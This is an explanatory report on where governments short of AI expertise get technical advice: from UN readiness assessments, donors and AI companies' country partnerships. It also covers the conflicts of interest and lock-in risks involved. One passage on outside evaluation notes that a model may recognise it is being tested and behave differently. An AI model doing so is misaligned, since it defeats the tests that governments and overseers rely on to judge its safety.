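# Where governments without AI expertise get their technical advice, and who shapes it

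## What must a government judge about AI, and what expertise does it lack?

Ministries buy artificial intelligence (AI) to read chest X-rays, flag doubtful tax returns or answer citizens' questions, and legislatures and regulators set rules for the people who build and use it. Both tasks require somebody in government to make technical judgements. Most governments rely heavily on outsiders for technical advice, meaning information or judgement about how AI systems work, what they can do or what risks they carry. The advisers include AI companies, UN agencies, aid donors, foundations, think tanks, consultancies, and the scientific and testing bodies of a few richer states. Some of them stand to gain from what the government decides.

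All governments depend on experts, but this becomes a problem when they cannot compare or check the advice they get. A transport minister who cannot check an engineer's calculations for a bridge can hire a second engineer, and there is a building code and a long record of bridges that stood or fell. A minister who buys or regulates AI often has one adviser, no settled code and no way to run a test.

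### Four decisions that need technical judgement

A vendor (a company that sells AI systems, cloud services or data centres to a government) might offer a health ministry software that looks for tuberculosis in X-rays. The software catches 90 percent of sick people and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy ones. In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 180 people per 1,000, and 90 of them are sick. In a village screening where 10 of every 1,000 people have it, it flags 108 per 1,000, and only 9 are sick. The vendor's accuracy figures are true, but the village needs doctors to rule out the disease in the other 99.

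So the official has to find out whether the product works locally as the seller claims. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a workable procedure. Officials measure how well clinics do the job without AI, learn what data the developer trained the software on, and test it on local cases, with separate results for each region and group of patients. They keep checking after launch, because accuracy drifts as conditions change. The local trial is the most expensive step because specialists have to judge the same cases by hand for comparison, and a country that wants such software is usually short of specialists.

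An accurate AI tool also may not benefit patients. AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease and saved thousands from blindness, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A care network that could treat those patients already existed. Such evidence of benefit is rare. The World Bank found that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

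A government must also judge which risks matter locally. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and a safeguard designed around American habits may miss an East African fraud that runs through mobile money, as the United Nations panel points out. Ordinary errors also vary by country. Researchers for the World Bank put citizens' questions about 20 public services in 166 countries to four leading models, which did better on countries where English is the main official language, even after the researchers allowed for income. Effects on jobs do not reliably carry over from one country to another either. The panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 percent among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Danish data. An official would need to know which languages people use with these tools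 and which frauds already circulate, and would need someone to try harmful requests in those languages.

Drafting a law takes different knowledge. The official must work out which harms existing consumer, data or employment law already covers, whether anyone could check compliance with a proposed duty, and which office would do it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach certain levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to specify what that means in practice. A country that copies the article either has no standard for measuring compliance or accepts one that others will write. The World Bank advises developing countries to treat such rules as starting points for experiment, since nobody yet knows how well they work, even in the countries that wrote them.

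A national AI strategy is a government document that sets aims, priorities and institutions for AI, usually without the force of law. The consultant Abubakari Saddiq Adams argued in CircleID's *Africa Is Adopting AI but Who Is Governing the Risks?* that even with such a strategy, somebody still has to approve systems, assess their risks and answer for failures.

Finally, a government must decide, without notice, how to react when a new model is reportedly dangerous. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in operating systems and web browsers. It was a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, which only a handful of companies can build. The New York Times reported that central banks and intelligence agencies around the world mounted emergency responses while Anthropic decided who could use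 the model. A competent official would have wanted to know whether the claim was true, whether it applied to the software local banks run, what to repair first, and how soon criminals would have something similar.

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could fix weaknesses, which is a sound reason to restrict a dangerous tool. But this left regulators outside the United States facing threats they could not independently assess, and several governments asked the company for access or a briefing, according to UC Today's *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears*. Anthropic, which had raised the alarm, also became the adviser on how serious the threat was.

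### People, access and evidence

These difficulties come from three separate shortages. A government may lack staff with the necessary skills, access to the models, or evidence from its own country. Money and training help much more with some of these shortages than with others.

The staff shortage is easiest to count. In a World Bank survey, 80 percent of low-income and lower-middle-income countries had no way of evaluating the AI they use, or only a basic one, which means checking that a project is running and counting its users. That is about 19 of the 24 such countries surveyed. Officials were describing their own agencies and are unlikely to have overstated the problem. In this group, 17 percent had formal guidelines on how civil servants may use generative AI (tools that produce text, images or code), compared with 54 percent of the richer economies in the survey. None of the low-income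 governments surveyed had enterprise licences, which give staff official access to such tools.

Regulators are short of money as well as skills. In low-income countries, 43 percent of data protection authorities strongly disagree that their budgets are adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries. The gap is wider for emergencies, with 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, as the UN's technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill noted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Those totals aren't adjusted for population or the number of systems to defend, but six teams would be too few even if they were.

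The surveys sort countries by income, so these figures partly hide the staffing problem of small states. Barbados is a high-income economy, but with fewer than 300,000 people it cannot keep an AI specialist in every ministry. At a summit there in November 2026, its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often get no chance to influence the rules that affect them. She also wanted a right to cut off a purchased model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A government can write that right into a contract, but it needs staff who can judge when to use it.

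Rich countries do better, but they are also short of expertise. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* collects surveys from 2024. In Britain, 70 percent of government bodies named skills as a barrier to using AI. Only a fifth of chief information officers in American states were even slightly confident that their technology staff had the expertise for generative AI. In a trade union study of 2,000 Australian public servants, 92 percent said they had received no AI training. The union had an interest in publishing a high number, and the Australian government has since opened a basic course to all staff. The surveys are also two years old, which is a long time in this field. Still, the Alan Turing Institute found that British regulators in health, finance, competition and communications all did not have enough AI knowledge, and Australia's financial supervisor has warned that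 its safeguards are not keeping pace with the technology, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank.

*Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*, from the non-profit Open Contracting Partnership, describes agencies that buy ready-made tools without the expertise to vet the vendor's claims or prices. It draws on interviews and workshops with more than 50 practitioners and experts. According to the OECD, an agency that hires contractors instead of building its own skills can lose the ability to understand the next offer, or even to know whom it should recruit, and so come to outsource more. By one British government estimate, a contractor can cost three to four times as much as an employee.

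Governments need only some kinds of AI expertise, though. The World Bank argues that they need people who understand how an office works, can turn that knowledge into requirements, and can hold a supplier to them. It says they rarely need people who can build advanced models, whose salaries they could never match. Chile's digital agency, for example, set up a test environment where it checks vendors' claims before full deployment, which its staff can do without training a model.

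Governments with skilled staff can still lack access to the models. According to the United Nations panel, developers design most safety tests of frontier models themselves, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Those results are hard to interpret from outside. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test, or may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and some of the more promising checks require examining the model's internal workings. The panel concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess these models. Britain has more of that expertise than almost any other country, but Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said that British banks had still not worked out access to Mythos at the end of May, as reported by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

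Governments can also lose access to a model. The White House put Mythos and a sister model, Fable, under export controls that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both because it could not easily comply, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both, but other governments now know that Washington decides whether they get access. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained files, partly avoid this problem. Any government with the computers and staff can run and test them, and nobody can revoke its copy, but others can also remove the safeguards.

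The lack of local evidence is the slowest of these shortages to fix. Research on what AI does comes mostly from high-income, English-speaking places. Even an official with excellent training and full access to a model would not know how it handles questions about maternity benefit in a language no developer has tested, until someone collects such questions, writes down the right answers and compares them with the model's. Often only the government has the records needed to do this, and many of those are still on paper.

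Advisers tend to offer the help they can supply, which may not be the help a government lacks. They usually offer training. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, cited by the World Bank, AI training for deputy ministers increased their support for AI in policy making and made them more likely to fund digital projects. These results do not show whether the training also made them better at telling good projects from bad ones, which matters most for a government with no one to test AI systems.

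### The chain that advice passes through

Before an official makes a decision, someone has to pay for the advice, write it and deliver it. In a ministry with its own experts, one office may do all three, but in poorer countries separate organisations often do them. In Malawi, for example, the World Bank is piloting a library of language data with the government and local media houses, with support from the Gates Foundation. Nothing suggests that anyone involved has behaved badly, but in such arrangements interests can influence any stage, from the funding to the official's decision.

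Whoever pays for the advice chooses its subject. A funder who cares about language data will pay for language data, and a ministry that needed a lawyer for its cloud contracts may never hear that it could have had one. The writer then chooses which risks and options to include, and a writer in a hurry will reuse the advice given to the last country. The person who delivers the advice has a less visible influence, because they are in the building when a question comes up. The official who decides has interests too. The World Bank warns that a national language model makes a better announcement than two years of cleaning up records, so a minister may favour the adviser who recommends the model.

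*Technical assistance* is advice, staff or training that an aid donor or international agency supplies to a government, usually free of charge. In Kenya, for example, the United Nations Development Programme and Microsoft created a centre that teaches digital and AI skills.

An adviser has a *conflict of interest* when the adviser, or whoever pays them, stands to gain from one answer rather than another. Microsoft has one when it helps to teach civil servants about AI, because it sells AI tools to governments. This proves nothing about the lessons, which may be excellent, and a company that makes the tools is an obvious choice of teacher.

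*Capture* occurs when public decisions persistently favour the interests of the industry they concern. It can happen through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies test products alongside a regulator. The World Bank cautions that if the regulator is passive, the companies can end up shaping the rules more than the government does. Showing capture requires a record of decisions over time rather than a single favourable ruling.

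*Lock-in* is a buyer's dependence on one supplier because changing to another has become too costly. It can begin before anyone signs a contract. For example, a vendor or donor might offer a benefits office a cheap chatbot pilot, which purchasing rules don't cover because the office hasn't bought anything yet. Over a year, the system gathers settings, corrections and records of past conversations. When the office invites bids, a rival would have to start from nothing, so the pilot's supplier has in effect already won.

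Asking a second adviser with a different funder gives a ministry less protection when the advisers can't test the model themselves. If the vendor, the consultant and the UN agency all rely on the developer's own tests, their advice rests on a single source of evidence.

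## What do UN agencies and aid donors contribute to national AI strategies?

UN agencies and aid donors give governments a good deal of free help with AI, much of it for national AI strategies. They pay consultants, run workshops, fill in questionnaires with officials and comment on drafts. A minister then launches the result as the country's own plan. That description may be accurate, but the published credits list who helped and rarely show how much they contributed.

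### Who has a strategy, and who helped to write it

Africa is the best-documented region. In *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape*, Munga and Quansah (2025) counted fifteen national documents by September 2025, twelve strategies and three policies. Zimbabwe has launched a strategy since then, so at least sixteen of the African Union's 55 member countries now have a published plan. Counts vary by source. In the spring of 2025 the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, found at least eight adopted strategies, including Lesotho's, which Munga and Quansah classed as a draft.

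World totals are even less precise. In 2023, the online repository run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held over 800 AI policy initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU. That figure includes laws, funds and programmes as well as strategies, so it doesn't show how many countries have a strategy.

Zambia's Ministry of Technology and Science led work on the country's 2024–2026 AI strategy, with help from several foreign partners. In July 2024 the minister, Felix Mutati, said the government was devising the strategy with the Tony Blair Institute and the Finnish government (Mulenga, 2024). The institute, which was founded by the former British prime minister and is funded largely by private donors, gave technical assistance. Finland and Open Spaces, a programme of the American aid agency USAID, also contributed. When the strategy came out in November, Mutati praised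 Zambian experts for their "immense input" and credited the foreign partners with helping to bring the content up to "acceptable standards" (TechAfrica News, 2024). Those standards were at least partly international, since the strategy commits Zambia to the AI frameworks of the African Union, the OECD and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

Under the plan, Zambia would set up a National AI Council, technical working groups for each sector and a centre of excellence, in stages of 100 days, one year and two years. The Global Center thought the goals far too ambitious for that timetable, because Zambia still has to extend reliable power and internet access. Within months of the launch, the American government dismantled USAID, one of the partners. Finland stayed, and ITWeb Africa's *Zambia strengthens Finland innovation ties* describes a joint pilot of AI in 20 health facilities.

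Zambia's AI strategy expires at the end of 2026, and UNESCO is helping with the next one. In June it opened a consultation in Lusaka on the country's readiness for AI, using a revised method that Zambia is among the first to try. Lusaka Times' *RAM 2.0 consultation to guide ethical, inclusive AI for economic growth* (2026) reported that Abdul Lamin, UNESCO's regional head for social sciences, told the meeting that having a strategy should not be mistaken for institutional readiness.

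In Kenya, UNESCO's assessment came first, and the government drew on it for the strategy it launched in March 2025. The drafters also held interviews, focus groups and town hall meetings and ran online surveys. The Global Center credits the drafters with proposals that include dates and places, such as AI hubs inside Kenya's special economic zones, whereas other governments proposed only "establishing an AI fund". Starting with the assessment probably helped, although Kenya also had a much larger technology industry to describe.

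Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in April 2023. Germany's aid agency GIZ supported the drafting through FAIR Forward, its programme for open AI in Africa and Asia, alongside a think tank called the Future Society and a Rwandan centre linked to the World Economic Forum. FAIR Forward had also backed the collection of open voice recordings in Kinyarwanda, the national language, which was sensible because the language had little digital material. It also meant that Germany was advising on priorities in a field where it already ran a programme.

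A UN agency or donor credited in a national AI strategy may have done anything from making a few comments on a draft to writing it. A ministry could show who shaped its strategy far more clearly by publishing the first draft and the comments on it than with an acknowledgements page.

### How UNESCO's readiness assessment works

In 2021 all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. They also asked the agency for a tool that would let a country assess how ready it was to follow the Recommendation. UNESCO published that tool, the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (RAM), in 2023.

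A UNESCO assessment starts when a government asks for one or when UNESCO's offices propose a country. UNESCO then looks for a senior politician to back the work, so that ministries will hand over information. It also sets up a national team, ideally with members from UNESCO, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, universities, civil society and business. An independent consultant or research organisation does most of the answering of questions and writing up of the findings.

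The questions cover five areas: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. Some ask for numbers, such as the share of people with electricity, the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, or the distance to the nearest data centre. UNESCO can fill in many of these beforehand from public databases. Others need a written answer from the team, for example on whether the national strategy has a budget, whether anyone has checked that it works, and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them.

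UNESCO trains the team at a launch event, and a second workshop may be held halfway through to find missing data. A wider group sees the draft report at a third workshop. UNESCO then publishes the report with a roadmap, drawn up with the government, that names the institutions to build or strengthen. The country can later ask for a new assessment to see whether anything has changed.

For India's AI readiness assessment, the law firm Ikigai Law was the implementing partner and the team consulted more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*. Chile's assessment, done with the consultancy Foresight, took about a year and ended with advice on updating the national AI policy. When UNESCO published the Chilean report, it described the assessment as part of its work with more than fifty countries. That figure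 includes countries at every stage of the process, so fewer reports were finished.

Governments do not normally have to pay for UNESCO's assessments of them. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, was UNESCO's partner for Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco, and supported the Indian report. The European Commission agreed to a €4 million budget to help the least developed countries write their own AI rules, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, EU Partner to Expedite Ethical Rule Implementation on Artificial Intelligence*. UNESCO fits each assessment to the available budget, and when money is short, one consultant may cover several countries.

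RAM gives officials a decent overview of their country's laws, skills and network infrastructure, but it doesn't test any AI system. A ministry that has completed one knows whether it has purchasing rules, but is no better able to tell whether the X-ray software on offer works in its own clinics. The government also helps to assess itself, and an official asked whether her ministry warns people about automated decisions has a reason to answer generously. UNESCO's safeguards are a mixed team, an independent consultant, a workshop on the draft, and publication of the report. These should help, provided that the civil society members know enough to object and don't depend on the ministry.

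### What the other agencies offer, and China

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) also assesses countries' AI readiness. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 UNDP assessments completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way. Governments asked for them, and they also suited UNDP's own plans in each country. UNDP gives no scores and does not present the 26 countries as typical. Its main conclusion is that "readiness" means something different once AI is already coming in through purchases, vendors' platforms and sector programmes. An assessment should then look for missing skills and growing dependence. This is closer to the problem a purchasing officer faces than most of UNESCO's questionnaire is.

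UNDP will also help write the strategy. In a presentation to UN country staff, it proposed combining long-term drafting with "quick wins" that a government could carry out at once, and keeping strategies in line with EU and international standards where relevant. Quick wins may keep a minister interested, but they also favour projects that can be publicly announced. In Guatemala, UNDP began an assessment with a presidential commission in October 2025 to inform a future strategy, according to the Joint SDG Fund, a UN financing body.

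The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, bases its framework on projects instead of governments. It collects real uses of AI that people submit and identifies the infrastructure, skills, data and rules each one needed. *AI Ready* (2026) is the framework's second edition, for which the agency engaged 88 experts from 38 countries. An engineer planning a crop-disease app would probably find it more useful than a national strategy, though people are likely to submit mostly projects that went well.

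The World Bank lends as well as advises, so its recommendations can come with the money to carry them out. This also gives officials who hope for a loan a reason not to challenge its advice. The Bank's procedure for checking a vendor's claims is among the most practical advice available.

The OECD mostly offers reference material. Its online policy toolkit helps officials map what they already have, set priorities and look up what others did. The OECD has also taken an interest in governance in other regions, such as Southeast Asia, the subject of its November 2026 post *From dialogue to delivery*. It influences non-members too, including Egypt and Zambia, which both tied their strategies to the OECD's AI principles.

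China offers training and diplomatic partnership. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, and that September China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced an action plan that included ten workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. In December, within weeks of publishing an AI strategy developed with British, Finnish and American help, Zambia joined China in launching a "group of friends" at the UN on the same subject. This looks like an attempt to avoid depending on one partner, a form of protection that a poor country can afford. The number of workshops doesn't show whether they make officials better judges of AI products, and the training trial in Pakistan didn't settle that question either.

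None of these programmes, by itself, gives a ministry test questions in its own languages.

### How good are the strategies, and are they copies?

*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scores twenty African countries out of 24 on twelve criteria. The criteria cover the design of the policy, the means to carry it out, accountability, and engagement with other countries and foreign investors. Egypt and Ethiopia each scored 20, and Kenya and Mauritius each scored 19.

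The exact scores don't deserve much weight. Egypt tied for first without clear budget lines or a binding AI law. Mauritius matched Kenya even though its new strategy was unfinished and its public-sector AI programme had 25 million rupees, compared with the 1.1 billion dollars Kenya had committed to its plan. Foreign investment also earns points, and Ethiopia's entry lists a planned data centre for AI and bitcoin mining led by a Russian company, which is weak evidence of how well Ethiopia governs AI.

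The broader findings are more reliable because anyone can check whether a budget or a law exists. Over half of the countries had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had added budgets, laws or ways of monitoring progress. Most relied on donors or on general technology budgets that governments can easily divert. Zambia's experience with USAID shows the problem with relying on donors.

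National AI strategies are often criticized for copying, including by officials. Munga and Quansah report that participants at a ministerial dialogue in Kigali in April 2025 warned against "copy-pasting" and wanted each policy to fit its own country. In the same discussion, participants asked governments to align their policies with the African Union's continental strategy. Both requests are reasonable, but a policy that follows the continental strategy closely will look copied.

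The strategies are similar. Munga and Quansah found that agriculture, government and health were common priorities, and that every country treated governance and talent as basic needs. Zambia and Zimbabwe both chose a National AI Council with technical working groups for each sector. Some of this similarity must come from shared advisers and templates, and some comes from shared circumstances. Most African economies have many farmers and few doctors, and councils with working groups are a standard way for governments to organise their work.

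Borrowing institutions is riskier than borrowing principles such as fairness and transparency, which are easy to copy and do little harm if nobody acts on them. The development scholars Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for governments that adopt the outward form of a working institution without its function, often because donors reward the form. An AI council without staff or a budget would be a clear example. Judging by the twenty-country scoring, form without function is the more serious worry, and it could affect a wholly original strategy just as badly.

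Zimbabwe's strategy suggests that governments can accept foreign help and still pursue local priorities. According to Wanyama's *Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy*, it emphasises local data infrastructure over foreign storage, and Ubuntu, an African ethic of shared humanity. The drafters used UNESCO's assessment, and the UN's resident coordinator attended when the president launched the strategy. The Global Center still asks whose priorities guide African AI when international bodies help to write the strategies and run the training. The British and Canadian aid programmes funded the research in which it raises this question, which suggests that some donors are willing to support such scrutiny.

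### Whose advice do officials find influential?

In 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2024, AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary, surveyed officials in developing countries about their foreign advisers. The surveys show how officials regard many of the organisations that contribute to AI strategies, but they cover development policy in general, so they can't show who shaped an AI strategy.

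For the latest round, *Listening to Leaders 2025*, Custer, Horigoshi and colleagues (2025) listed about 66,000 government officials, heads of companies and charities, independent experts and local representatives of donors in 148 countries and territories. About 49,000 received the emailed invitation and 3,250 answered, a response rate of 6.6 percent. Each respondent named a policy initiative they had worked on in the previous five years and selected the foreign organisations that had given advice or assistance. They then rated how influential each organisation had been on the decision to pursue the initiative, and how helpful it had been. The table shows the results for some of the advisers that work on AI. The last two columns count only people who had worked with that adviser and rated it "quite" or "very" influential or helpful.

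| Adviser | Gave advice or assistance (%) | Influential (%) | Helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 48.1 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| UNDP | 45.2 | 79.8 | 88.6 |
| United States | 39.5 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| Germany | 26.9 | 77.7 | 87.8 |
| UNESCO | 19.4 | 73.3 | 86.2 |
| China | 14.4 | 74.6 | 80.8 |
| Finland | 3.0 | 64.2 | 77.6 |

The last two columns show that officials found the World Bank about as influential as it was helpful. UNESCO's influence score was 13 points below its helpfulness score, and Finland and Germany had similar gaps. Officials seem to value these three advisers more for help with things they had already decided to do than for suggesting what to do. If the same holds for AI, fears that UNESCO or Finland dictates national strategies are probably exaggerated, and the lenders deserve a closer look.

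China's score has moved around. It made the ten most influential partners in 2020 and had dropped to 24th by 2024.

There are several reasons to treat these survey results with caution. The response rate was low, so the people who answered may be those who get on best with donors, and the researchers' weights can correct only for differences they can observe. The question doesn't separate advice from money, so a workshop and a loan are counted the same way. Respondents rated only organisations they had dealt with. The surveys' funders include the World Bank, UNDP, USAID and Germany's development ministry, all of which respondents rated, either directly or as part of their donor country. The researchers also treat influence as a sign of good performance, but citizens might see it differently if they learned that 88 percent of the World Bank's partners call it influential over their decisions.

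In the first survey, aid agencies that spent a disproportionate share of their money on technical assistance had less influence with governments, William & Mary reported. This is only a correlation, and agencies that send many advisers may work in places where influence is hard to gain. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a donor can control a country's policy by lending it a few experts.

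### What the agencies need, and what they offer in return

A UN agency's interests are less obvious than a vendor's because it has nothing to sell, but it does need money. Custer and colleagues describe rich countries giving less core funding to the UN system and the World Bank and more to single-issue funds. UNESCO is under particular pressure because the United States, which supplied about 8 percent of its budget, announced in 2025 that it would leave. Money earmarked for AI is therefore very welcome. An agency with a grant for readiness assessments has a reason to find that countries need them, and staff whose contracts depend on the next grant have a reason to recommend a follow-up.

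UNESCO says the results help it tailor its later support to each country. A good adviser would do this, so the practice need not be cynical, though an adviser looking for more work would do the same. The first question on its form is whether the government plans to implement UNESCO's own Recommendation.

Donor governments have their own interests. Finland's delegation to Zambia came under its minister of economic affairs, and a successful health pilot could help Finnish firms as well as Zambian patients. The EU would gain if countries with no AI law wrote one like the EU's.

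Several UN bodies may work with the same government on AI and digital policy. In 2023 ITU listed 408 AI projects of its own and of 46 other UN bodies. Zambia has had UNESCO's consultation, a partnership between UNDP and the Tony Blair Institute on its digital plans, and, in 2026, an ITU profile of its digital innovation. Each of these probably required interviews and data from a fairly small group of officials.

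It is harder to show that the agencies compete for mandates. They would have reason to, since an agency that leads on AI can expect to attract the money for it. But ITU and UNESCO jointly lead an inter-agency working group on AI with more than 40 members, and a readiness report on Bangladesh on UNDP's website starts from UNESCO's Recommendation. The record does show crowding. A ministry can limit the extra work by insisting that the second agency reuse the first one's data, and it is in a good position to insist because each agency needs countries to work with.

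There is still a good case for advice from UN agencies. Nearly every government adopted the UNESCO Recommendation, including those that no company would consult, and member states asked for the assessment tool. The help is free, and the reports are public, which consultants' reports often aren't. A government can also complain to an agency's governing bodies, where it has a vote or a regional representative, but it has no comparable recourse with a foundation or a software company. For a small state with two or three people working on digital policy, a UN agency may be the only available adviser that is neither selling something nor acting for a bigger country.

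That accountability is to governments, though, and an agency that needs a ministry's goodwill to work in a country will find it awkward to say publicly that the ministry's own use of AI is the problem. Earmarked funding weakens the accountability further. Member states together set UNESCO's programme, but a donor that pays for four assessments has a say in which countries get them.

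## What do AI companies tell governments, and what do they gain from it?

AI companies know far more about the technology than UN agencies do, but they profit when governments buy it. The company that built a model may well know how often it gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili. A UN consultant helping a ministry with its national strategy usually can't provide that information, but she gains nothing if the ministry buys the model.

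AI companies' sales staff answer governments' questions before and during a purchase. The companies also train officials and supply tools free or at a discount under partnership agreements, which usually have no legal force. They publish papers on what a country should do about AI, and they lobby on bills that would regulate them. These activities overlap. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announces its country partnerships, policy papers and government discounts under the same heading, "Global Affairs".

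### Why officials go to the companies

A developer runs the internal tests on its model, sees how millions of people use it and receives many of the first reports of misuse. That is why governments first heard about Mythos's abilities from Anthropic. Companies also hold much of the data on who uses AI and for what. Anthropic has agreed to give the Australian government figures on farming, mining, health care and finance from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its Claude models. A national statistics office would struggle to collect similar data by itself.

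The legal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and that in AI those people mostly work for the dominant companies, which have a stake in the advice.

AI companies have a reasonable case for advising governments, because a regulator who refused to speak to developers would write worse rules. OpenAI says that many governments have asked it for help, and its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) compares AI to electricity and argues that it should work in local languages and respect local laws. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announces tools, training and expertise for public bodies that oversee security agencies' use of AI. These bodies are often short of technical staff, so the offer may do real good, although they would be learning about AI from a company that sells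 it to governments.

A developer knows its own model well, but not the clinics where a ministry would use it, the state of the ministry's records, or how a rival's product would perform on the same cases. It also has little reason to advise a ministry to buy nothing.

### What a country gets from OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries (OpenAI, 2025), an international extension of Stargate, its programme to build very large data centres in the United States. OpenAI's partners in Stargate are the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is a major donor to the Tony Blair Institute. OpenAI offered to help governments build data centres at home, give citizens a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and set up a national start-up fund with local money and some of OpenAI's. In return, partner countries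 would invest in expanding Stargate worldwide, and so in what the company called "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI said it would coordinate with the American government and presented the programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI.

The first agreement followed these terms closely. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would get a one-gigawatt data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts expected in 2026, and would invest in Stargate sites in the United States. Few countries could afford to pay for help with investments like these.

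Most later agreements are smaller and vary widely. By January 2026 OpenAI listed eleven countries: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Norway's entry is about a hydropowered data centre, and Estonia's is about ChatGPT in every secondary school. Not all the partners are governments. The Australian entry describes work with a data centre company, employers and banks, and German agencies would get OpenAI's tools through the software firm SAP.

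Ten of the eleven countries are high-income, and the eleventh, Argentina, isn't poor. OpenAI puts their combined population at over 350 million and their economies at about 15.4 trillion dollars, or roughly 44,000 dollars a person. The programme began with countries that had money, energy or many ChatGPT users. Most of them can find other advisers, and the governments with the fewest alternatives were mostly absent. The schools programme reaches somewhat further, to Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago, but its first group included no low-income country.

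OpenAI has since added partners. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens the paid version of ChatGPT free, and Singapore joined the schools programme that month. In November Chile's science ministry signed an agreement to explore using AI in its own paperwork, train civil servants and support start-ups. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, reports that the agreement is not binding, commits neither side to investment or purchases, and leaves each side's contribution to be decided later. An American Commerce Department programme that helps AI firms win deals abroad supports the agreement, and OpenAI is one of the programme's main partners. Chilean civil servants would therefore be trained by a company that sells AI, with support from a foreign government that wants the company to sell more.

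Chile has some protection because it already has an AI plan with 177 actions across 14 ministries and a digital agency that tests vendors' claims. A country with neither would find it harder to distinguish the training from the sales pitch.

Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI in the same month, covering areas from government permits to the state investor Mubadala (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Meanwhile, funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of 20 to 30 billion dollars for the company (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If they join, they will profit when governments use more of OpenAI's products. Their investment could give the region some say over the company, but it would also make it harder for local officials to recommend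 a competitor.

The training and school projects are easier to judge, because OpenAI publishes some numbers. OpenAI (2026) reported that 84,000 teachers in Kazakhstan had finished a course on AI and that 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about 34 each. In an early survey of Slovak universities, more than nine in ten teaching staff said they were more productive and saved around five hours a week. People tend to overestimate the time a new tool saves them, and those who like the tool are more likely to answer. A team in Slovakia's education ministry also used OpenAI's agents to draft new professional standards for teachers. This was probably convenient, but the ministry will need people who can notice what the draft left out.

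Estonia has the best arrangement of the group. Its education ministry leads the project through a foundation. The University of Tartu and Stanford University are working with OpenAI to study how ChatGPT affects learning among more than 20,000 students, and OpenAI has promised to publish the findings. If it publishes them whatever they show, Estonia will have evidence from its own classrooms, which most governments lack.

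### The "capability overhang"

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) describes a problem with how countries use AI. It defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, George Osborne (2026), a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI for Countries, warned that a few countries would pull ahead and others might fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse.

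The argument has three steps. AI can already do long and difficult tasks, but most people use it for simple ones. People who use the advanced features report saving more time. So a country that gets its people to use AI more deeply will become more productive, and OpenAI for Countries offers the schools, courses and partnerships to bring this about.

To measure depth, OpenAI counted "reasoning tokens", the pieces of text that a model generates while it works out an answer. Harder questions usually take more of them. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay 20 dollars a month, those at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Among more than 70 countries, those at the top used three times as many per subscriber as those at the bottom.

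The first of these figures shows little, because heavy users of almost any product consume several times as much as the typical user, and that gap doesn't mean the typical user has a problem. In the country figures, Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use, ahead of many rich economies. OpenAI takes this to mean that deep use doesn't depend on wealth. A likelier explanation is that a 20-dollar subscription is expensive in Pakistan, so the few people who buy one are programmers and others with demanding work. OpenAI admits in its note on methods that subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually intensive users, so the ranking is a poor guide for a Pakistani minister.

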